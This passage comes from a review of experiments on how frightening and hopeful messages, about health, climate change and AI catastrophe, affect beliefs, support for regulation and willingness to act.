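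Shen and Dillard reanalysed an experiment on flu vaccination in this way and found that fear rose and then fell, and that the shape of a person's fear curve predicted how far the message persuaded them. People who feared needles had a different curve from those who did not. *Threat appeals and persuasion* reports a similar result for dental floss, where a peaked curve predicted a change in people's intention to use it. *Putting the Fear Back Again (and Within Individuals)* describes such findings as consistent across studies that measured fear several times.

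If this is right, the amount of fear matters less than whether it has subsided by the end of the message. The bare warning ends by raising fear, while the treaty warning gives the fear a chance to subside. However, researchers can't randomly assign people to feel relief, and some people's fear may have fallen because they already intended to get vaccinated.

### Reactance

A warning can also fail because it annoys people. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel someone is restricting their freedom become motivated to win it back, and called this motivation reactance. *When Visual Communication Backfires* presents the theory as a four-part sequence in which a person believes they are free to choose, something threatens that freedom, reactance follows, and the person tries to restore the freedom. They might do the opposite of what they were asked to do, or attack whoever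 sent the message.

Early theorists thought researchers could only infer reactance from its effects, according to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*. In 2005, Dillard and Shen made it measurable by treating it as a combination of anger and negative thoughts about the message, including counterarguments. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a questionnaire based on this approach. Participants first rated statements about the threat to their freedom, such as "The message tried to manipulate me." They then rated how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry the message made them feel, and how negative their thoughts were while watching. Their reactance score was the average of the anger and negative-thought ratings.

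Bossy language is the best-known trigger of resistance to a message. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* reports that people find "you must" and "you have to" more threatening than "you could" or "consider". It cites an organ donation message that began "Stop the denial!" and said that any reasonable person would consent. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?* adds that people feel more threatened the more they sense that someone wants to correct them. Giving reasons seems to help. In *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, unexplained changes to the settings produced more negative thoughts (d of about 0.4) and more anger (d of about 0.3) than explained ones.

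Witte's model classifies reactance as a form of fear control, a way to stop feeling afraid. But reactance comes from feeling pressured and wanting the pressure to stop, so someone who isn't frightened by AI at all can still get angry at an essay that tells them what they must think.

In *Health Messaging During a Pandemic*, Bigsby and Morrow (2022) gave 224 Americans one of eight messages about COVID-19 that differed in threat and efficacy information. The differences had no effect on whether people intended to wear masks or wash their hands. People who were more afraid were slightly more inclined to wear a mask (a correlation of 0.12, which was not statistically significant), while people whom the message angered were less inclined to (−0.36). Fear and anger also tended to occur together (0.31), so a frightening message could in principle encourage mask-wearing through fear and discourage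 it through anger. These are only correlations, though, and people who had already decided against masks would probably have found any message about masks annoying.

The distinction matters for AI because efficacy information, the usual remedy for fear control, may not reduce reactance. It gives frightened people something to do, but Bigsby and Morrow cite one study in which it reduced the sense of threatened freedom and another in which it made no difference. A call to action can even add pressure. In the treaty warning, "write to your representative tonight" is a command with a deadline. "If this worries you, you could write to your representative" contains nearly the same efficacy information and should provoke less reactance.

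Complaints of fearmongering may also come from concern about deception, which *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists as a separate motive from threatened freedom. Politer wording won't reassure a reader who suspects that an AI company is exaggerating the danger to make its product sound powerful, because that reader doesn't feel pressured. They would need evidence or a messenger who isn't selling anything.

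### What averages hide

Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but their 248 results vary far more than chance alone would produce. The standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.45, according to a rough calculation from their published figures. If the true effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.29, about a quarter of them are below zero. So fear appeals probably did backfire in some of the experiments, although no one has found a feature that reliably identifies which.

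Familiarity with the danger may help explain whether a more frightening message persuades or backfires. In a 1974 study by Smart and Fejer, more frightening messages about marijuana had an effect of −0.17 on the intentions of users and −0.05 on those of non-users. The effect of a message about a fictional drug was 1.66. People had no experience of that drug, or prior opinion about it, to weigh against the warning. If familiarity matters in the same way for AI, people who use chatbots every day will be harder to alarm than people who have barely heard of them.

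Even if a frightening message in an experiment is slightly persuasive on average, it may leave a minority less convinced than before. Researchers can detect this only by questioning everyone before and after the message or by grouping people by their prior beliefs.

### The climate megastudy

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The control group read a passage from a literary text.

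The researchers measured four outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about climate on social media. They could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each one.

| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No reliable change |
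| Support for climate policy | Lower among people with low to moderate initial belief |
| Willingness to share information | 12.1% higher, the largest gain of any intervention |
| Trees planted | Lower |

The gloomy message was the best of the 11 interventions at getting people to share, but it made them do less when action took effort. Making climate change feel closer in place and time raised belief the most, by 2.3%. This agrees with the finding from health research that messages work better when they address people's own susceptibility.

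The clearest boomerang effect in the study is the fall in policy support among people whose initial belief was below about 65 on a 100-point scale. Average belief was about 86, so these people were a minority, and average policy support showed no decline overall. The researchers estimated initial belief with a statistical model instead of asking about it before the message, so the exact cut-off is uncertain.

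The tree result is harder to interpret because the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and participants may have run out of patience before a boring task. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five interventions increased tree planting, but the gloomy message wasn't one of them. They also suggest that gloom made planting a tree seem futile. *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* looks more closely at the 5,167 people in the gloomy group, who rated eight emotions, including fear, anger, helplessness and hope, and reports that these reactions predicted climate-friendly outcomes.

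A campaign about AI catastrophe that judges its messages by how often people share them could easily choose the wrong ones. A terrifying post might spread widely while lowering support for regulation among the doubters it reaches. But AI catastrophe is a much less familiar and much less politically divided subject than climate change, so it may have fewer committed doubters to alienate.

### Arguments about AI risk

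The most extreme danger may not make the most persuasive warning about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a message test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. That would fit Higbee's idea that worse dangers seem less likely. But the themes also differ in how personally relevant they feel, so the test can't show that the level of fear caused the result.

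The research group AI Impacts surveyed people before and after they read an argument, so the results show whose views shifted and in which direction. Katja Grace (2024) ran the survey with Nathan Young and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* About 570 Americans took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the probability again.

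In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%, and the starting median was 11%. If the arguments had no effect and people raised or lowered their estimates at random, a gap this large would occur about 6% of the time.

The 15% are not clear evidence of a boomerang effect, because many of them may have answered carelessly or forgotten their first number. People also moved more in both directions when they answered with a slider, which makes it hard to give the same number twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Grace and Young also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and people found it more compelling than most of the real ones.

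The arguments were also not written to frighten. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets them out in short numbered steps, for example that humans will build AI systems that pursue goals and will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The survey therefore shows how little a dry argument moves people, but it didn't test whether a scarier version would do better. The arguments that raised estimates most were about human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as a rival species or as agents with bad goals did less well, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. That appeal included a 5% chance of extinction as an example, and a commenter on the post suggested that people with higher estimates had moved down towards it.

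Counterarguments had the most striking effect. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. When Grace and Young removed the objections, estimates rose overall. They didn't randomly assign people to see the objections, so other differences between the polls could have contributed, but Grace thinks the objections were the likely cause.

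In a 1953 study, the students who heard the least frightening lecture were also the best at resisting a rebuttal a week later. Public warnings about AI catastrophe attract rebuttals within hours, but most experiments on frightening messages measure people's reactions before they hear one. These experiments therefore probably overstate how much persuasion lasts once people hear the other side.

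## How do frightening and hopeful messages about AI compare in tests?

Only one experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to frightening and hopeful messages about AI catastrophe. The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most, while the hopeful one increased support for regulation at least as much. Other tests have compared a warning with no warning, praise of AI with criticism of it, or one danger with another, so they provide less evidence on the choice between fear and hope. Nearly all of them recorded what people said they thought or would do rather than what they did.

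### The Oxford experiment

Johanna Roniger ran the experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article covered only these dangers, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the emotions they had felt while reading and answered questions about AI.

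People who read the fearful article rated existential risk from AI highest, followed by readers of the mixed article and then of the hopeful one. The clearest changes were at the ends of the scale, which ran from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% answered 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to answer 1.

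The articles' effects on policy support varied by policy. All three raised support above the control group's level for having a federal agency regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the three articles did not differ significantly. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest after the fearful article. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also more inclined than the control group to look for information about AI's risks and to start a conversation about them in the next six months, though these effects were small.

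Roniger also looked for mediators, the feelings or beliefs through which an article changes people's answers. The fearful article raised perceived risk mainly by frightening people, and it would have raised it further if readers had found it as credible as the other articles. The logic is the same as in Boster and Mongeau's calculation for the drive model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fearful article raises felt fear by 1 point but lowers the article's credibility by 0.4 points, and each point of fear or credibility goes with 0.5 points more perceived risk. Fear then adds 0.5 points, lost credibility takes away 0.2, and the article raises perceived risk by 0.3.

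Evidence may do more than a softer tone to make warnings credible. In the focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a real incident made catastrophic risks plausible to people who had not been convinced by warnings from AI company bosses.

Fear was also associated with more support for regulation. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this because readers found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work (a form of response efficacy). As in the health experiments, both the threat and a believable remedy seem to help.

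Feelings of hope, however, went with less support for a pause, possibly because the hopeful article described efforts to reduce the risk. A reader who thinks those efforts are going well has less reason to want AI development stopped. The treaty warning from the first section offers a different kind of hope, because the good outcome depends on governments adopting the treaty. A campaigner who wants AI development halted should probably prefer that kind of hope to good news about safety research.

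### How far to trust it

The experiment randomised the articles but not the emotions, so fear could look like a mediator without having caused anything. Someone who already worried about AI may have felt more fear while reading and also given higher risk ratings. The experiment also used just one article for each tone. Roniger wrote all three to keep them comparable, but acknowledges that they must have differed in other ways. Most obviously, the hopeful article contained information about ways to reduce the danger, so the study can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the hopeful tone.

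The lack of a significant difference on regulation doesn't show that the articles worked equally well. With about 300 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.23. That is roughly the gap Tannenbaum and colleagues found between fear appeals with and without efficacy statements, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage for the hopeful article.

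The study could also have produced false positives, because it covered many outcomes without firm hypotheses about them. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false positive even if nothing has any effect. The results on seeking information and starting conversations are the most doubtful, because the effects were small and people often don't do what they say they intend to.

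It is also an early result. Two of the questions copied polls from 2023, when most Americans had heard much less about AI catastrophe than they have now. Roniger called for validation of the findings, but nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of fear, hope, a mixture of the two and a control.

### Frightening texts since then

The closest recent test used a frightening text but no hopeful one. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe.

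Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are if people's views changed than if they didn't. Researchers usually call a Bayes factor above 10 strong evidence. It was about 37 for views on safety testing and about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society. The packet did not clearly change how strongly people agreed that humans could lose control of AI, which is surprising for a text about catastrophe.

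Only the result on AI's effect on society is easy to interpret. For safety testing and loss of control, participants answered different questions before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions about testing led to gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The analysis also compared the 97 readers' answers with their own earlier ones, not with those of people who had read something else.

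If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it matters for anyone who warns about AI in order to get stricter rules, because safety testing is one of the main remedies proposed. A frightening text that makes testing seem useless raises perceived threat and lowers response efficacy, which the EPPM predicts will lead to fear control. A writer who wants mandatory testing therefore has good reason to explain how tests can catch a dangerous system.

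The other 718 participants read neutral explainers about AI. Half of the explainers described AI systems in human terms, as things that think and make decisions, and the other half described them more mechanically. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. The explainers did not vary fear or hope, so this is weak evidence about either, but it suggests that the content of a text matters more than its style.

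Newcomers seem to be the easiest to alarm. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, for an average gain of 12 percentage points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Across all 89 people, the share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors.

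Vividness may also help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story was about an individual victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, and the study's advice is to use vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim. This advice is hard to follow in a warning about extinction, because there is no actual victim yet to describe.

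### Good news about AI is a different kind of hope

The hopeful article in the Oxford study suggested that people could avert a danger. Optimistic articles about AI more often claim that it will make life better, which gives readers no particular reason to want protection from it. Experiments on "positive" and "negative" messages about AI usually test this second kind of optimism.

In May 2024, researchers with funding from Georgia State University ran a large experiment of this type. They had 829 Americans read a mock news article about AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another 877 read an article of similar length about the harm AI could do in the same areas, such as more surveillance or students who never learn to write. A control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI, which the other groups also read. Everyone then answered questions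 on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on harms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health care and so on | 0.40 more positive | 0.80 more negative |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | 0.24 higher | 0.67 lower |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | 0.21 higher |
| Belief that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications | No significant change | 0.31 higher |
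| Trust that science solves problems rather than creating new ones | No significant change | 0.22 lower |

The article on harms had at least twice the effect of the article on benefits, and was the only one to change views on regulation. But even this mild article made readers a little less trusting of science, which is awkward for people who warn of an AI catastrophe, because they often appeal to what scientists say.

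These effects are larger than those in a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which used single sentences with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read a sentence about AI's benefits, and 55% among those who read one saying AI could end humanity. The effects may differ because a full article gives people more reasons to change their minds, but the studies also asked different questions in different years.

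In the Georgia State experiment, the article on AI's benefits didn't reduce demand for regulation. People can come to expect more good from AI without wanting less oversight, so a campaigner can probably admit that AI has benefits without weakening support for regulation. The article didn't increase that demand either, but there was little reason to expect an argument for AI to do so. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fear works better than hope in a campaign for AI safety.

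### Which danger do people find most compelling?

The Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise the public on AI's risks, ran the message test mentioned in the previous section. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages over two days in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The foundation wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

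The test used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which people choose between messages instead of rating each one. Each question shows four messages, and the respondent picks the most and least compelling. If the four are about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and someone picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least, those two choices show how the respondent ranks five of the six possible pairs. Jobs ranks above the other three, and children and weapons both rank above extinction, but the order of children and weapons remains unknown.

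Each person in the Seismic test answered 15 such questions, with the four messages drawn at random each time, so every message came up about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to take the share of people who picked it as most compelling and subtract the share who picked it as least compelling. Here are invented results for one question put to 100 people:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
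|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 55 | −0.45 |

The scores add up to zero whatever the messages are, so the table might look the same whether all four messages could get thousands of people to write to their representatives or none could persuade anyone. MaxDiff is good at ranking messages, but without a control group it can't show that even the top-ranked message has any effect.

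In the real test, messages about jobs did best, those about children also did very well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk had the lowest average of all. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

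Three messages per theme is a small sample. One message, in which someone describes a chatbot therapist that made them doubt reality, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better or worse extinction message could also have shifted the average for existential risk, though that theme scored lower and would have needed a larger improvement to reach the same level.

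More importantly, the test compared topics rather than frightening and hopeful messages. A message about a chatbot harming a child may well be more frightening than one about human extinction, and the harm is easier to imagine. Seismic attributes extinction's low ranking partly to people's reluctance to think about death, but the ranking would look the same if people found extinction implausible.

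People were also judging what would move them, and the research on health booklets described earlier suggests that they are not very good at this. Seismic's own focus groups give another reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore be the most compelling and still lead few people to write to their representatives.

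A message can also score low on average but draw a strong response from a minority. In the invented table, ten people out of 100 found extinction the most compelling message. A campaign that needs mass approval should ignore them, but one that needs a few hundred committed volunteers might want them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act, and treats that community as unusual. A campaign can talk about both extinction and present harms, since Hoes and Gilardi found in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that extinction stories don't displace concern about present harms.

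### Quotations and campaign videos

The Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans on real statements by people who want to shape opinion on AI. It removed the speakers' names and showed the quotations in random order (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*).

The most popular statement was by Pope Leo XIV, who said that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" in their work; 60% of voters agreed. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against working people and installs a rich elite had the next highest net agreement, with 44% agreeing. The three optimistic statements did less well. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted faster scientific progress and a better quality of life; 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted to cut red tape so that American companies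 win; 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. The investor Marc Andreessen called AI perhaps the best thing civilisation has created and its development a moral obligation; 32% agreed and 31% disagreed.

Hawley's statement offers a warning but no remedy, and more people agreed with it than with any of the optimistic ones. But the voters were already pessimistic. When asked which description came closest to their view of AI's future, 71% chose "a big threat" or "concerning", and only 8% chose "exciting". They may have agreed with whatever was closest to their existing opinion, and the survey did not test whether any quotation changed it. The pope's statement is neither especially frightening nor especially hopeful, and it is hard to disagree with. None of the quotations was about extinction.

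Toscano and Stone conclude that praise of AI as a moral cause has limited appeal, while Altman's more specific hope about science does better. That seems right, because a particular benefit, such as a new treatment for a disease, is probably easier to accept than a claim about the destiny of civilisation. The finding may be useful to people who want to sound hopeful.

Political consultants have run many more tests than academics. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Like the treaty warning, the example script opens with a threat, in this case mass unemployment, and then presents a plan. The plan guarantees people a new job, health care and housing, and makes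 the companies that profit from AI pay for these.

This suggests that a severe threat followed by a large remedy can work, but it doesn't show what the remedy adds, because the published results don't compare the script with a version without the remedy. The results also measure support for a party rather than for an AI policy, and a viewer might like the promise of free health care but have no opinion about AI.

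The script also says AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that this figure has no credible basis and is far from mainstream research estimates. ITIF is a think tank with a favourable view of new technology, and it also accuses Blue Rose of asking leading questions for partisan ends, but its objection to the figure doesn't depend on who makes it. Message tests measure the immediate effect on viewers, so a false claim can score well even if it could later discredit the campaign.

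### Earlier studies of media coverage

Before the Oxford experiment, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about existential risks, tested whether ordinary media coverage changes people's minds. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) reports ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

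That gain of 6.8 percentage points is about five times the gain in the AI Impacts survey, where people read short numbered arguments. Famous speakers and video may be more persuasive than written arguments, but the surveys also used different questions and samples. Neither survey had a control group that answered twice without reading or watching anything about AI risk.

Georgiadis also asked people to list the most likely causes of human extinction before and after they saw an article or video. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on which one they saw. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked about extinction a minute later, so this measures memory at least as much as belief. The study also counted every rise as an effect and grouped every fall with "no effect".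 This can be misleading, since many people in the AI Impacts survey lowered their estimates.

Most of these participants were new to the idea, and more than 90% had not named AI or robots among the three most likely causes of extinction before seeing the coverage. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a similar pilot study of 100 people, in which short explainers raised concern about AI and support for regulating it. AI has since become far more familiar. If newcomers change their views most, as they did at Harvard, the same coverage would probably have a smaller effect today.

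Of the tests in the table below, only Roniger's compares fear with hope about the same danger.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | 1,200 Americans | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article, or control | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions | Fearful article highest on risk and a pause; no significant difference between articles on regulation |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans | Before and after a "Doomsday" packet | Views of AI | More negative about AI's effect on society; less confidence in safety testing |
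| Georgia State experiment | 3,036 Americans | Article on benefits, article on harms, or definition only | Views of AI and regulation | Article on harms had larger effects and alone raised support for regulation |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | 1,063 Americans | 18 messages against one another | Most and least compelling message | Jobs first, existential risk last |
| Toscano and Stone | Almost 6,200 Americans | Five anonymous quotations | Agreement | From 60% (Pope Leo) to 32% (Andreessen) |
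| Blue Rose Research | Over 1,000 videos | Videos on different topics | Support for Democrats | Populist videos about AI raised it most |
| Georgiadis | 500 Americans and Dutch | Before and after an article or video | Estimated chance of extinction from AI | Rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |

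## Does hope move people to act?

On average, hopeful messages make people only slightly more willing to act. Nearly all the evidence is about climate change, and it suggests that what people feel hopeful about matters more than how hopeful they feel.

Psychologists generally describe hope as a response to a future that someone wants and thinks possible. Many also require a route to that future. *Hope as an enabler of climate change adaptation*, for example, argues that hope can spur people to adapt when they have identified both goals and pathways to them. Others count the route as efficacy and use "hope" only for the feeling. Two researchers can therefore agree on which sentence made a message work but disagree about whether it worked through hope or efficacy.

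Hope differs from optimism, which means expecting things to go well. Someone who gives a treaty a 10% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe can hope it succeeds without being optimistic. Hope also differs from reassurance, which means telling people that the danger is small or that somebody else is dealing with it. "Enough letters could get us a treaty" offers hope, "we'll probably be fine" is optimistic, and "the companies have this under control" is reassuring. A campaigner might call all three hopeful, but only the first gives the reader a reason to act.

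### The case for hope and the case against

The communication researcher Robin Nabi argues that a persuasive message works by moving people from one emotion to another. In a fear appeal, the threat section frightens readers and makes the danger matter to them, and the efficacy section then turns their fear into hope. According to *Code red for humanity or time for broad collective action?* (2022), a 2018 experiment on climate messages by Nabi's team supported this sequence. Shen and Dillard similarly found that fear should rise and then fall, but in Nabi's account readers must also end up hopeful, not merely calm.

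The EPPM has no role for hope, so Han, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Hope mingled with fear*, added it to the model. They ran three experiments on news reports about climate change, with 429, 762 and 1,669 people. Perceived threat and perceived efficacy were both associated with stronger intentions to act, and fear and hope appeared to mediate these associations. As in the Oxford experiment on AI articles, this doesn't show that the feelings caused the stronger intentions.

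The best-known evidence against hopeful messages comes from *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016). Global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years, and Hornsey and Fielding tested whether hearing about such progress motivates people. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about efforts to cut emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and were less motivated to help as a result. The optimistic message also didn't raise people's sense of efficacy, contrary to what supporters of hopeful messages had expected.

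So the optimistic message lowered perceived threat without any offsetting gain. An AI company's announcement that its safety tests catch more dangerous behaviour every year might well have the same effect. However, the result comes from comparing good news with bad news, so it doesn't show that good news leaves people less motivated than no news.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of hope. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger et al., 2023) describes a theory by Martijn van Zomeren's group in which hope helps people cope with a stressful problem either by encouraging them to work on it or by soothing them so that they no longer feel any urgency. Critics call the second kind "hopium", from "hope" and "opium". The distinction resembles Leventhal's between danger control and fear control, except that the emotion is pleasant.

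### Which hopeful messages work?

Geiger and colleagues pooled 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which included actions, intentions, support for policies and looking for information. People who felt more hopeful were somewhat more engaged (a correlation of 0.18), but this depended heavily on what they were hopeful about. The correlation was 0.40 for hope about actions people could take themselves or with others, and 0.13 for hope about climate change in general. It was −0.40 for hope that climate change isn't serious or will go away without major changes. These correlations don't establish that hope leads people to act, since being active may also make people hopeful.

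The experiments are more informative. They tested 33 ways of making people hopeful, and the average effect on engagement was d = 0.08, close to the 0.06 that Bigsby and Albarracín found for fear appeals about the environment. The effect of hopeful messages varied widely by type.

| What people received | Number tested | Effect on engagement (d) |
|---|---|---|
| An in-depth experience, such as a training programme or computer simulation | 2 | 0.49 |
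| A message that the reader's own contribution can make a difference | 2 | 0.18 (marginal) |
| A message that the problem is important | 6 | 0.12 (marginal) |
| A message that society can solve the problem | 12 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| A combination of these | 8 | Not significant |
| A message that action will keep conditions as they are | 3 | About −0.18 (marginal) |

Most people would call the message that society can solve the problem hopeful, but it had almost no effect. Researchers told participants about new climate policies or solar panels, for example, or showed them pictures of marches, none of which gave the individual reader a part to play. One of the two messages about personal contribution did give readers a part, by explaining that a government agency was likely to take ordinary citizens' feedback into account.

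The treaty warning doesn't tell readers that representatives take notice of letters. The climate results suggest that adding this could do more to move readers to act than another paragraph on what governments can do, although two experiments are too few to be confident.

The last row of the table also matters for AI, because the most basic promise of a campaign against catastrophe is that life will carry on. But Geiger and colleagues warn against reading much into the negative result. Those three studies compared "conditions will stay the same if we act" with "conditions will get much worse if we don't", so they may only show that the threatening version was stronger.

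Hope may not be what makes the successful messages work. Apart from one outlier, the messages that raised hope the most did not raise engagement any more than the others. The averages alone would look like good evidence for hope. The messages raised hope by 0.31 on average, and multiplying this by the correlation of 0.18 between hope and engagement gives an expected gain of about 0.06, close to the 0.08 that the experiments found. Geiger and colleagues suggest that hope could be incidental, something people feel when they learn what to do.

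Defenders of hope reasonably reply that its main benefit is to keep people engaged for years. The experiments barely test this, since only three of the 24 measured engagement after the first session. Only one of the 46 studies looked at activists.

A newer and much larger meta-analysis, led by Mario Herberz and Tobias Brosch of the University of Geneva, covers all kinds of climate messages across 71 publications and 216,033 people. According to Muser Press' *Emotional climate messages motivate more action* (2026), almost all of the 15 strategies had a small positive effect, and stories and messages that inspired awe at nature did better than scientific facts. Awe differs from hope, since a beautiful landscape gives people something to protect without showing them how to protect it. Studies that followed open science standards, which make it harder to report only favorable results, found somewhat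 smaller effects.

The exception was messages about responsibility, such as "success depends largely on you", which had little or no effect and may have provoked reactance (resistance to feeling pressured). This limits the advice to give readers a part to play. A warning can inform readers of what their letter can do, for example by saying that representatives count letters on AI, without pressuring them by saying that humanity's survival is up to them.

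### Pictures of a good future

Some people who write about climate change or AI try to inspire readers by describing the world after the problem has been solved. Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it?*, ran a preregistered experiment on this approach, meaning that they published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They randomly assigned 382 Americans to read one of four blog posts. "Our Dark Climate Future" described floods, heat and disease in 2040. "Our Bright Climate Future" described a 2040 in which people had come together, burning fossil fuels could be illegal, and farming helped local ecosystems recover. A third post put the dark text before the bright one, and the control group read about handwashing. These are the average answers on seven-point scales, adjusted for political ideology:

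| Blog post | Intention to act | Fear | Hope | Counterarguing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 4.20 | 3.88 | 2.52 | 3.09 |
| Bright future | 3.78 | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.57 |
| Dark, then bright | 3.68 | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.54 |
| Handwashing | 3.65 | 1.63 | 3.55 | 2.86 |

None of the differences in intentions was statistically significant. With about 95 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around d = 0.4 or larger, far above the usual effect of hopeful messages. The bright post's lead over the handwashing post works out at roughly d = 0.08, the same as the average effect in the 2023 meta-analysis.

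The other columns show that people who read the bright post were more hopeful than those who read either post with a dark section, but not significantly more hopeful than the control group, who read a post about handwashing. Readers of the bright post also argued against it more than the control group argued against theirs, perhaps because there is little to dispute about handwashing. Audiences have shown similar disbelief towards a techno-optimist script about AI.

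A bright vision seems to work best on people who are already confident that citizens acting together can deal with climate change. Participants rated this confidence before reading. The bright post raised hope only among those with above-average confidence, and it provoked extra counterarguing only among the rest.

Readers finished the dark-then-bright post frightened and no more hopeful than the control group. This may not count against Nabi's theory, because the post didn't closely follow the sequence Nabi describes. That sequence moves from a threat to something that would reduce it, while the bright half of the post mostly described what the world would be like once people had succeeded. Troy and colleagues suggest that readers may have been confused by two incompatible futures with no indication of which was more likely.

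### Hope and letters to politicians

The Canadian experiment in *Code red for humanity or time for broad collective action?* came closer to what an AI campaign would want to know, because it measured whether people sent a prepared letter to their member of parliament after reading a message. All 308 participants, who were given the chance to send one, supported at least one of eight environmental groups, and ranged from newsletter subscribers to active donors. Some read about the UN's "code red for humanity", with wildfires and deadly heatwaves. Others read that the pandemic had shown how strong society is when people work together, and that it was time for bold collective action.

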